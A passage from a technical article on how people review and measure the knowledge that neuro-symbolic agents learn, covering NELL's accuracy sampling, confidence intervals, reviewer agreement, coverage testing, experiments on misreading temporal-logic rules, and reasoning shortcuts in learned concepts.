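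A rejection should leave a record too. Otherwise, a language model that later reads the same logs may propose the same item again. If the reviewer rejects an item because it is false, the reviewer can supply a counterexample for the agent to learn from as a negative example. If the item is merely unsupported, the agent can look for more evidence. In Instructo-Soar, when an instructor denies that pushing the button turns on the light, the agent abandons its explanation and guesses a rule for when to push the button. It then asks the instructor to confirm the new rule, so one rejection can lead directly to another review.

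Changing a rule doesn't change the neural network that produced it. If a reviewer deletes every false statement about iron that K4 has produced, the detector will still fire on coal. *Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability* (Mileo, 2023) addresses this gap by proposing a cycle, for applications such as medical imaging, in which experts add, remove or modify rules extracted from a trained network. Some of the validated knowledge would then be used to train a new network. This is a proposal rather than a tested system.

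### Using an item before anyone has checked it

Builders can also let the agent use new items provisionally. Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2023) did this in *Automating Knowledge Acquisition for Content-Centric Cognitive Agents Using LLMs*, with phrases synonymous with verbs in a language-endowed agent's lexicon. The agent first generates simple sentences from the formal meaning of one verb sense, such as "A leader employed a human" for "employ" meaning to hire. GPT-3.5 then suggests phrases with the same meaning, such as "hire on", "take on" and "bring in". The system collects sentences containing each phrase, either from the language model or from a large collection of real texts, and asks the model which of them use the phrase in the intended sense.

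The agent stores each surviving phrase with examples and marks it "learned". It can use the phrase immediately, but it may treat the new sense as less reliable than established ones when choosing between interpretations. A knowledge engineer, who maintains the lexicon, is supposed to inspect the entry later, edit it if necessary and remove the mark. Oruganti and colleagues expect this to be much less demanding than writing entries by hand. They support this with examples rather than timings or error rates, and they announce an evaluation on all 1,153 senses of transitive verbs in the lexicon.

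One example shows an error that a review of stored entries would miss. The language model accepted two of the four sentences for "bring in", including one about a leader who brought in a new employee. But the system eliminated the phrase because another sentence used it for introducing regulations. "Bring in" can mean "hire", so the automatic check discarded a useful phrase. The engineer sees only the stored entries, so some review time should go to a sample of rejected candidates.

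A provisional mark is also useful only if someone eventually removes it. If the agent learns faster than the engineer reviews, most of the lexicon will eventually carry the mark, which will then do little to help the agent choose between entries. It would help to start with the marked entries that the agent uses most, or those whose errors would do the most damage.

*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a Soar agent that can check a language model's answers against its knowledge of the current situation, then ask a human partner to confirm a new fact before acting on it. Checking first saves the partner's time because the agent can discard answers that contradict the situation. However, the project had done little to connect a language model to this agent, so the scheme is still mostly a design. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses no human confirmation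 in its main loop. One language model writes Soar rules, another criticises them, and the system tests them by running them. These tests can reveal that a rule is badly formed or fails in the cases tried, but the two models may share an error that those cases don't test.

In business software, people often approve an agent's actions rather than its knowledge. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, describe their own platform, which serves 22 industries with more than 650 agents and blocks sensitive operations until a person authorises them. Refusing permission stops the action, but if the action came from a wrong rule, the rule stays in place and the agent can make the same request the next day. If the trace shows which items of knowledge led to the request, someone can use the refusal as an occasion to check them.

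### How people corrected and scored NELL

People cannot review every item when a system learns millions of them. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) describes the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that began reading the Web in January 2010. It extracted beliefs, for example that people serve tea with biscuits, and used them to train itself to extract more. By July 2017 it held about 117 million beliefs, including 3.81 million with high confidence. A belief counted as high-confidence if one of NELL's components gave it a confidence of at least 0.9, or if several components had proposed it independently.

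During NELL's first 802 rounds of learning, people marked its beliefs as wrong 85,088 times, an average of 1,467 a month. Project members made most of these corrections in the first two years, and visitors to the project's website and its Twitter followers took over later. Even if each correction had concerned a different high-confidence belief, the total would equal only about 2 percent of the number NELL held in 2017.

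These corrections can't be used to measure NELL's accuracy, because nearly all of them were negative and the volunteers chose which beliefs to look at. A visitor is more likely to report an obviously false belief about a famous city than a subtle mistake about an obscure enzyme. To measure accuracy, Mitchell and colleagues needed a separate review of beliefs chosen by a sampling procedure.

The team selected 31 predicates (18 categories, such as "river", and 13 relations) and reconstructed NELL as it stood at twelve points between 2010 and 2016. For each predicate, each version ranked its 1,000 most confident new predictions. The lists excluded predictions that people had already given feedback on, so that the test measured NELL's reading ability and not the volunteers' corrections. From each list, the team took the top 10 predictions, 20 random ones from ranks 11 to 100, and 20 random ones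 from ranks 101 to 1,000. Because the lists overlapped, this left about 350 distinct predictions per predicate, or about 11,000 in all. The team judged each one by hand and found that accuracy had improved over the years.

To estimate accuracy from a sample like this, weight each group by the number of predictions it represents. Suppose that, for one predicate, all of the top 10 predictions are correct, along with 18 of the 20 sampled from the middle group of 90 and 12 of the 20 sampled from the last group of 900. The estimate for the whole list is (10 × 1.0 + 90 × 0.9 + 900 × 0.6) / 1,000, or about 63 percent. The unweighted figure, 40 out of 50 or 80 percent, is too high because the last group makes up 900 of the 1,000 predictions but only 20 of the 50 sampled.

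The results also varied widely between predicates. Among NELL's 1,000 most confident predictions, precision was well above 95 percent for rivers and body parts, but well below 50 percent for machine learning authors and for matching capital cities to countries. Some errors had a common source. For example, NELL had learned to strongly associate phrases ending in "layer" with positions in sports teams, so it accepted "cloud layer" along with "defence layer". Correcting "cloud layer" removes only one error, but a reviewer who notices the pattern can correct the association and remove all the errors it causes.

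Precision can also fall as a knowledge base grows, because the easy items run out first. NELL first learned common emotions such as gladness and loneliness, and later added "cavilingness" and phrases that don't name emotions. A team that measured the precision of the first thousand items therefore can't assume that the next thousand are equally good, and should draw a new sample from the later additions.

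### What a sample says about precision

Suppose an agent has stored several thousand items. A reviewer draws 200 at random and finds 170 of them correct. The best estimate of precision is 170/200, or 85 percent. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure, and a common approximation for the 95 percent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct items in the sample and n is the number sampled. Here it gives 0.85 ± 0.05, so the interval runs from about 80 to 90 percent. If people repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true precision.

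The formula doesn't include the total number of stored items, so a sample of 200 is about as informative for a knowledge base of 10,000 items as for one of 10 million. The formula overstates the sampling error when the sample is a large part of the knowledge base, and a reviewer who checks every item has no sampling error. Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving it takes four times as many items. To get from ±5 points to ±2.5, the reviewer would have to check 800 items instead of 200.

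The approximation fails when a sample contains no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. In that case, the reviewer can find the highest error rate at which a clean sample would not be surprising. If 3 percent of the items are wrong, the chance of drawing 100 correct ones is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A clean sample of 100 is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 percent, or about 300 errors in a knowledge base of 10,000 items. The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size, so a clean sample of 300 lowers the limit to about 1 percent.

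An overall figure can also hide a group of items with many errors. Suppose the 200 items include only ten prohibitions, all correct. The error rate among prohibitions could plausibly be as high as 26 percent, because at that rate ten items would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.74¹⁰) of containing no errors. If prohibitions are especially important, the reviewer should draw a larger, separate sample of them and then weight the groups by size, as with NELL's ranked lists.

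These intervals account only for sampling error. They assume that the reviewers judged every sampled item correctly, but reviewers make mistakes.

### When reviewers disagree

A simple way to check whether judgements are stable is to have two people judge the same items independently. Suppose two reviewers assess the 200 items with the following results.

| | Second reviewer: correct | Second reviewer: wrong |
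|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: correct** | 160 | 14 |
| **First reviewer: wrong** | 10 | 16 |

They agree on 176 items, or 88 percent. That sounds good, but two people who mostly answer "correct" will often agree by chance. The first reviewer accepted 87 percent of the items and the second accepted 85 percent. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, they would still both say "correct" for about 74 percent of the items and both say "wrong" for about 2 percent, which makes about 76 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

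κ = (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These reviewers agree on which items are wrong much less often than the 88 percent suggests. Of the 40 items that at least one rejected, both rejected only 16.

Precision in the sample could range from 80 percent, if all 24 disputed items are wrong, to 92 percent, if all are right. That range is wider than the sampling interval, so resolving the disputes would be more useful than drawing more items. A third person can decide them, or the two reviewers can discuss them. Reviewers who do so often find that they were answering different questions. One may have rejected K1 because it omits stone, while the other accepted it because every agent in the records had some. In that case, the instructions for reviewers need to state whether a rule must hold in every situation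 it covers. After changing the instructions, the team has to review the affected items again.

Both reviewers may agree and still be wrong, since they may have the same outdated manual. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same difficulty in NELL, which had several classifiers judging the same phrases. If at least three classifiers do better than chance and make independent errors, you can calculate their accuracy from their rates of agreement alone. For example, if each pair agrees on 82 percent of yes-or-no questions, each classifier must be right 90 percent of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. NELL's classifiers didn't make fully independent errors, but in a test on 15 categories, a version of the method with a weaker assumption came within 0.01 of their true accuracy on average. The same calculation would work for three human reviewers, but people who trained together and read the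 same paraphrase are likely to share some mistakes, which would make the calculation overestimate their accuracy.

### Saving effort and weighting by use

Reviewers spend much of their time understanding the source. Suppose a reviewer needs four minutes to read a maintenance report and one minute to judge each item drawn from it. Reviewing 200 items from 200 different reports takes 1,000 minutes. With cluster sampling, the reviewer instead picks 40 reports at random and judges five items from each, so reviewing 200 items takes 360 minutes.

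The saving has a price, because items from one report tend to be right or wrong together. If the language model misread the name of a machine, every item from that report may be wrong. The loss of information depends on the number of items per cluster, m, and on a correlation, ρ. The correlation is 0 if items from the same report are no more alike in correctness than any others, and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. The sample behaves like a simple random sample that is smaller by a factor of

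1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five items per report and a correlation of 0.25, the factor is 2. The 200 clustered items are then worth only 100 independent ones, and the interval widens from ±5 to ±7 points. Clustering can still pay. In the original 1,000 minutes, the reviewer could cover 111 reports and 555 items, worth about 277 independent ones, and get an interval of about ±4 points. With a correlation of 0.75, however, the 555 items would be worth only about 139, and the simple sample would be better. A small trial shows which case applies. (Reports that yield many items also need a proportionate chance of selection, or the reviewer has to correct for their size afterwards. Otherwise, items from short reports will count for too much.)

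So far, every item has counted equally, but agents use some items constantly and others never. Suppose that 100 of an agent's 1,000 items account for 90 percent of its uses of knowledge, and that reviewers estimate from samples that 97 percent of these items and 80 percent of the rest are correct. The precision of the knowledge base is then about 82 percent, but the agent uses a correct item about 95 percent of the time. The figure weighted by use is more relevant to how the agent performs today, while the unweighted precision is more relevant to what will happen when its tasks change.

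A reviewer can estimate the second figure by drawing decisions at random from the agent's traces and checking the items behind them. The traces have to record which items the agent used, including each time a rule prevented an action. Otherwise, a mistaken prohibition may seem unused even though it affects the agent on every turn. Rarely used items can also be important. A rule about shutting down a machine in an emergency may apply once a year, but somebody should review it whether or not it appears in the sample.

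### Looking for what is missing

A reviewer can't find K3, the missing rule for placing a furnace, in any of these samples because they contain only items the agent has stored. For example, if an agent has 200 rules and 170 are correct, its precision is 85 percent. Its coverage is complete if its game needs exactly those 170 rules, but only 10 percent if the game needs 1,700. A sample of the stored rules looks the same in both cases.

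To measure coverage, reviewers need a list of what the agent should have learned, drawn from a source other than its knowledge base. This is easy for a small, closed category such as countries or planets, because anyone can compare the agent's list with a complete one. NELL found most of the world's countries in its first few hundred rounds, but it had no way to detect that it had finished. It also kept looking for planets after it had found all the real ones, and proposed "counter earth" and an asteroid.

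There is usually no complete list of what an agent should know, so people write questions that it should be able to answer. Ontology engineers call these competency questions. For the crafting game, people might ask what the agent needs to place a furnace, whether it can collect iron with its bare hands and what it has left after making a table. Good sources of questions include manuals, the tasks that the agent will have to perform and the people who do the work now. Question writers shouldn't look at the knowledge base first, because they would tend to ask about what is already there.

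The answers must come from the explicit knowledge alone. If the language model helps, it may supply an answer that the knowledge base lacks, and the gap will stay hidden until the model gets a similar question wrong. A symbolic reasoner that uses only stored items either derives an answer or returns none. Suppose it answers 39 of 60 questions correctly, 6 incorrectly and 15 not at all, so coverage of the list is 65 percent. The 15 unanswered questions point to incomplete knowledge, and the 6 wrong answers point to incorrect knowledge that a sample of stored items may have missed.

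The right answer to some questions should be "no", because over-general rules would score well on a list without such questions. For example, the question "can the agent make a stone pickaxe without stone?" would expose K1.

The 65 percent applies to the agent's work in general only if the questions are representative of that work. A quickly written list probably covers the obvious facts, which the agent is also most likely to have learned. Drawing situations from traces avoids this bias. In OntoAct's games of Mars, for example, explicit cost rules covered only about 20 percent of the crafting and placement commands. But traces contain only situations that the agent reached. If an agent can't place a furnace, its traces won't show what it might have done with one, so questions from people who know the whole game are still necessary.

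The list also becomes a poor measure of coverage if the builders use it for repairs. Once they have added a rule for each of the 21 questions the agent failed, the agent will answer all 60 correctly, but its coverage of everything else may hardly have changed. They can avoid this by using only some of the questions to repair the knowledge base and testing it on the rest.

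## How reliably people find errors in readable rules

The case for human review is that people can check symbolic knowledge because they can read it. Researchers often make this claim but rarely test it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable and found 25. Three of them cited research on human understanding, but none applied that research in its method, and none asked anyone besides its authors to interpret the formulas. Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment.

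### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about what happens over time. In signal temporal logic (STL), the rules constrain measured quantities, such as the distance between two robots. The operator G means that a condition holds throughout a period, and F means that it holds at least once during the period. A simple specification might be:

G[0,30](distance to the nearest opponent > 1) ∧ F[0,30](distance to the flag < 1)

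This requires a robot to stay more than one space away from every opponent for 30 steps and to reach the flag at some point in that time.

Siu and colleagues showed 62 adults a series of maps for a game of capture the flag. The blue team wins if it avoids the red agents, which never move, and brings a flag back to its home region. Each map came with a specification that constrained blue's movements, which was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win the game. Participants chose among three answers: the specification is valid, it is invalid because no plan can satisfy it, or it is invalid because some plans that satisfy it let blue lose. If you delete the first half of the formula above, for example, the robot still has to reach the flag but may walk past an opponent on the way. Like K1, the pickaxe rule that omits stone, such a specification lacks a condition and therefore allows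 too much.

Each participant practised with feedback and then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. The specifications appeared in three formats: the raw formula, an English version with one statement per line, and a decision tree.

On average, participants judged 45 percent of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This is better than the roughly 33 percent expected from choosing among the three answers at random. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so participants would have done better, scoring about 50 percent, by answering "valid" every time.

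Participants also tended to approve specifications. They were right more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but the reverse held when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. This is a natural way to read a rule, but it can't reveal a missing condition. For example, a reviewer who checks K1 by imagining an agent with wood and stone will find that the rule works.

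The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English text, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Familiarity with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, helped a little (its correlation with score was 0.28), but scores varied widely among the 13 people who rated themselves familiar. These 13 were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. An expert's confidence would therefore give a team little help in deciding which items need a second look.

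### Asking people to show their work

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples, which teachers call active learning (the term has a different meaning in machine learning). They used a simpler game, in which one blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Participants judged ten specifications and this time could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

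A control group only answered "valid" or "invalid". The other two groups first had to draw routes on the map: three that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, a program checked whether each route satisfied the specification and rejected those that didn't.

Accuracy was 62 percent in the control group, 66 percent with active learning, and 67 percent with active learning and feedback. These differences were not significant. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The extra work roughly doubled the time, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. These averages exclude eight people who met Hurley and colleagues' criteria for having given up, which left only 13 to 15 people in each group. With groups this small, the 5-point gap between the control group and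 the group with feedback is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 15 points, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit.

The routes help explain why the exercise achieved so little. Without feedback, 34 percent of the routes people drew broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. But people who wrongly approved an invalid specification were *more* likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They had found three winning routes and missed the losing one. Three successes can't establish that a specification is valid, just as the crafting agent's twelve successes with stone couldn't establish K1.

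It would be a mistake to read the two experiments as an improvement from 45 to 65 percent.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Three | Two |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Mean accuracy | 45% | 65% |
| Margin over random guessing | 12 points | 15 points |
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols in each specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
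| People who gave up | No exclusions reported | Excluded |

The number of answers accounts for most of the 20-point difference, and the games and specifications also differed. Both experiments still show that people make many mistakes on small, artificial problems.

The two experiments gave different results on the bias towards approval. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of whether a specification was valid, but Siu and colleagues found a similar bias when they reanalysed data from an earlier study, in which people judged whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. The bias is therefore likely but not certain, and its size probably depends on the task. Most participants in both experiments were new to the notation, and a reviewer who has worked in a plant for years might do better with rules about that plant.

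### Common misreadings

Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022). That project began after a speaker at a research colloquium made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL), and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. LTL is related to STL but deals with true-or-false statements at successive steps. Over two years, Greenman and colleagues gave questions about LTL to students in a logic course and to 29 researchers who had used it before, mostly in formal methods. Many of the questions were about a panel of coloured lights.

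| Rule, in words | What it means | How people misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Red until green | Green comes on at some point, and red stays on until then | Green may never come on, provided that red stays on |
| Red until green | As above, and red may stay on after green comes on | Red must go off when green comes on |
| If red is on, it is on three steps later (with no "always") | The rule applies only to the first step | The rule applies whenever red is on |
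| Always, if red is on, it is off at the next step and on at the one after | Once red comes on, it blinks, but it may never come on | Red blinks forever |

The first misreading was especially common among students, and about half of those in one round made it. People also attached a correct condition to the wrong step. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments with Z, another specification language, in which trained computer scientists fell back on the habits of everyday speech. These habits may also explain some of the errors in the table, since "until" is less exact in conversation than in logic. An English paraphrase that uses "until" is therefore still ambiguous.

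People made more mistakes when writing rules than when reading them. In the 2021 course, 23 percent of the students' translations from LTL into English were wrong, compared with 47 percent of those from English into LTL. The researchers' error rates were 15 and 28 percent. A reviewer who spots a fault may therefore introduce another while fixing it, so a second person should read any edit to the formal version of a rule.

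### Understanding a rule and noticing that it is wrong

Other experiments support the value of readable rules. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defines the comprehensibility of a logic program as how accurately people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly. In its experiment, 43 students who knew logic programming saw facts from an invented branch of chemistry, in which a hidden concept had the same structure as "grandparent". One group of 22 first tried to work out the concept from examples, and only one student wrote the correct rules. The others scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on questions about applying the concept.

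Muggleton and colleagues then showed the students the rules that the program Metagol had learned from the same examples. Their average score rose to 5.24. Practice may explain part of this rise, but probably not most of it, because students who saw the rules from the start scored 4.33, not significantly lower. People can therefore use learned rules that they couldn't have found themselves.

In an earlier experiment with 78 students, the hardest program to understand defined "ancestor" recursively, which means that the definition refers to itself. This name didn't appear in the program, and only 32 students worked it out. They answered 5.75 of 7 questions correctly on average, while the 39 who gave a wrong name answered 3.08. Asking reviewers to name or restate a rule is therefore a quick way to check whether they understand it. It doesn't seem to help them understand it, however, since students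 who named the program before answering the questions did no better than those who named it afterwards.

These results are compatible with the temporal-logic experiments because the two measure different things. Metagol's rules were correct, and the students only had to apply them. A reviewer has to notice when a rule is wrong. Someone who understands K1 perfectly will conclude that an agent with one wood and no stone can make a stone pickaxe. To reject K1, they also need to know the game and to think of that case.

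*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured both abilities in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, which, for example, added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, but both versions nearly always made the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

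People who saw the formula with two features were the best at predicting the model's output. This agrees with Muggleton and colleagues' finding that readable knowledge is easier to apply. The model's price was far too high for the last test case, an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

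A pricing formula isn't a logical rule, and the participants were not property experts. Still, the experiment separates predicting a model from correcting its mistakes, which people often treat as the same thing. The short formula made the model easier to predict, but people who could see a formula, short or long, were worse at correcting the model's large mistake. Those who saw the long formula, with all eight features, were also the worst at predicting the model's output.

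### Reviewing the work of current agents

Recent studies of language-model agents have found similar problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that would not have revealed the fault, and some misread the evidence when they had it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies in which people checked the traces of an agent that operates a computer. When given the usual detailed list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had large effects.

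Both studies concern what an agent did, not the rules it had learned. A reviewer of learned rules usually has more time, since the agent need not act on a rule until someone has approved it. But a rule has no single outcome to inspect, so the reviewer has to imagine the cases where it would apply. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks, so their error rates may not carry over to ordinary work.

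*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. If evaluators miss errors and feel confident anyway, the reported quality of these systems could be too high.

### Correcting an estimate for reviewer error

If a team knows how often its reviewers make mistakes, it can correct its estimate of precision. Let a be the share of sampled items that the reviewers approve, s the share of correct items that they approve, and r the share of wrong items that they reject. If p is the true precision, the approved items consist of correct items that the reviewers rightly approved and wrong items that they missed:

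a = sp + (1 − r)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (a + r − 1) / (s + r − 1)

Suppose reviewers approve 95 percent of correct items but reject only 60 percent of wrong ones. If they approve 85 percent of a sample, the estimated share of correct items is p = (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82 percent.

In a sample of 200, that means about 164 correct items and 36 wrong ones. The reviewers approve 170 items, of which about 15 are wrong, and reject 30, of which about 8 are correct. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel out, so the corrected figure is only 3 points lower than the original, even though the reviewers missed 40 percent of the errors. If the agent keeps only the approved items, about 91 percent of them will be correct.

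The correction depends heavily on r. The same approval rate implies a precision of 87 percent if reviewers reject 80 percent of wrong items, but 71 percent if they reject 40 percent. If s + r = 1, reviewers approve wrong items at the same rate as correct ones, so the denominator is zero and the reviews contain no information about precision.

To estimate r, a team can plant known errors among the items and count how many the reviewers reject. It can make these errors by removing a condition from a correct rule or adding an unnecessary one. The planted errors should be about as hard to spot as the agent's real ones, or the estimate of r will be wrong. The team can estimate s the same way, using items it has already confirmed by other means. It must leave all planted items out of a and remove the wrong ones before the agent can use them.

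A few planted errors aren't enough to estimate r precisely. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, the best estimate of r is 60 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 40 to 80 percent. Precision could then be anywhere from about 71 to 87 percent, before allowing for sampling error in a. The correction also magnifies that sampling error, because it divides by s + r − 1. For a sample of 200 items, the margin of ±5 points becomes ±9.

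A second reviewer can catch some of the errors the first one misses. If two reviewers with the rates above made independent mistakes, and the team rejected any item that either reviewer rejected, it would reject 84 percent of wrong items (1 − 0.4²) and approve 90 percent of correct ones (0.95²). The gain will be smaller if both reviewers tend to overlook the same kinds of case.

### Aids for reviewers

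The most promising aids change what reviewers do before they see the answer, or what they look at. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 people to estimate the apartment prices before learning anything about the model. The participants then saw the model's predictions and could revise their own. Those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had in the first two experiments. This comparison between experiments is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups would be.

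The fourth experiment did assign people at random. Some of them saw a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Without the note, people who saw the formula were again less likely to correct the model's large mistakes than people who didn't. The note essentially removed this disadvantage, which showing the formula had caused, but it did not make people who saw the formula better at finding mistakes than the others.

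*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. Tests of a review tool should therefore measure how many errors people catch as well as whether they like using it.

Explanations have had mixed results. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai and Langer, 2022) reports that people understood learned concepts better when they encountered the concepts in order of increasing complexity. It also cites an earlier study in which machine-learned explanations helped people learning a game in some ways and harmed them in others. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who studied on their own with people who read explanations written by language models or by experts. It concluded that the language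 models' explanations were not yet good enough to teach people the strategy in the study. Reviewers may therefore struggle to understand an agent's rules if the agent relies on a language model to explain them.

Concrete traces seem useful, but the evidence depends on who chooses them. Participants in Hurley and colleagues' study gained little from drawing their own routes. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a program, STL Debugger, that generates the examples itself, so that users can compare what a formula allows with what they intended. The researchers found it helpful when writing their own formulas for driving scenarios, but this is a report of experience, not a controlled comparison.

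Hurley and colleagues suggest that programs should look for edge cases, in which a plan only just satisfies a specification. One of their participants did something similar without a program, by imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and asking whether the rules would stop it. Greenman and colleagues think that people would have avoided the blinking-light error if they had been asked for one sequence that satisfies the rule and one that breaks it. Siu and colleagues propose showing several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that people can't simply approve the one they are shown. They also suggest training reviewers in the skills of auditors and others who look for ways around rules. All of these proposals still need testing.

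A review program could combine several of these ideas. For K1, the reviewer might first answer whether an agent without stone can make the pickaxe, and only then see the rule. A team could test this procedure by planting the same errors in two sets of rules, reviewing one set with the program and one without it, and comparing how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct rules they reject.

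## Checking whether learned symbols mean what their names say

Reviewers can't detect a wrong grounding like K4, the iron detector that also fires on coal, by reading the rules. This problem rarely arises in an ordinary logic program, because the programmer who names a symbol also decides when it is true. In a neural-symbolic agent, a network computes whether the symbol is true, and the name usually plays no part in the network's training. If the designers renamed "iron" to "symbol 7" throughout, the network would learn the same thing. To find out what a symbol means, reviewers have to compare its values with the agent's inputs.

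### Right answers from wrong symbols

Designers often train the network on final answers alone because labeling every concept in every picture is expensive. Training then adjusts the network based on whether the rules derive the right answer from its concepts, so the network can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it reaches right answers using concepts with unintended meanings.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define this formally. Let x be an input, y its answer, and c one possible assignment of values to the concepts. The network, with parameters θ, gives each assignment a probability pθ(c | x). The rules K determine which answers are possible for each c. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all the assignments:

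pθ(y | x; K) = Σ p(y | c; K) · pθ(c | x)

Training tries to maximise the average log-likelihood of the correct answers over the n training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ log pθ(yᵢ | xᵢ; K)

If p*(G | X) is the distribution of the true concepts G, the network has learned a reasoning shortcut when

L(θ) = max L(θ′) and pθ(C | X) ≠ p*(G | X)

The first condition means that no other parameters would fit the training answers better, and the second means that the concepts are still wrong. Longer training can't repair a shortcut, because the network already has the best possible score.

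The smallest example uses two bits. The answer is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a network classifies pictures of the two bits but labels each 0 as 1 and each 1 as 0.

| True bits | Correct answer | Network's bits | Answer from the network's bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
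| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every answer is right and every bit is wrong. The table contains all the possible inputs, so more training data wouldn't help either.

In their survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) count the shortcuts in this task. A network that sees both bits at once could map each of the four true pairs to any of four pairs, which gives 4⁴ = 256 maps. The answers stay right as long as equal pairs go to equal pairs and unequal pairs to unequal ones. That leaves two choices for each true pair, or 2⁴ = 16 maps, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. If the same network has to read each bit separately, only the correct map and the flip remain.

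*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy "if P, then Q" simply by always reporting that P is false. The paper describes this as a particular problem when rules, not labelled examples, provide most of the training signal. For example, a network trained mainly on "if there is a pedestrian, stop" could satisfy the rule by never reporting a pedestrian.

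### When a pedestrian counts as a red light

In the best-known example of a reasoning shortcut, a self-driving car follows the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose its network labels both pedestrians and red lights as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, so the error can't be detected from its driving, even if the training pictures include every combination of lights and pedestrians.

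The confusion becomes dangerous when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues imagine using the same network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when there were pedestrians in the road and could kill someone, even though the new rule is sensible and the network works as it did before.

Even in the original car, the wrong symbol makes explanations misleading. Someone who asks why the car stopped for a child will be told that there was a red light. The wrong symbol also undermines formal verification, because a proof that the car stops for every "pedestrian" covers only what the network classifies as a pedestrian.

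The ambulance is a thought experiment, but Marconato and colleagues also measured concept quality on real dashcam images, from the BDD-OIA dataset, in their 2023 paper. They tested DeepProbLog, which combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. It had to decide which of four actions were allowed, using 21 concepts such as "red light" and "obstacle". They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both false alarms and misses. When trained on the actions alone, it scored 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts.

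Some of that gap reflects the difficulty of the pictures. A network that Marconato and colleagues trained directly on people's concept labels scored only 60.3 for concepts. The lack of concept labels therefore seems to account for only about 21 points of the gap from a perfect score.

### Comparing symbols with people's labels

The most direct check is to have people label the concepts in a sample of inputs and compare their labels with the network's symbols. As in a review of rules, they should label the inputs before they see the network's output. A confusion table shows which symbols the network assigned to each true concept. In this invented example, people labelled 400 traffic pictures, 100 of each kind.

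| People's label | Network: red light only | Network: pedestrian only | Network: both | Network: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | 97 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Pedestrian only | 95 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 96 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
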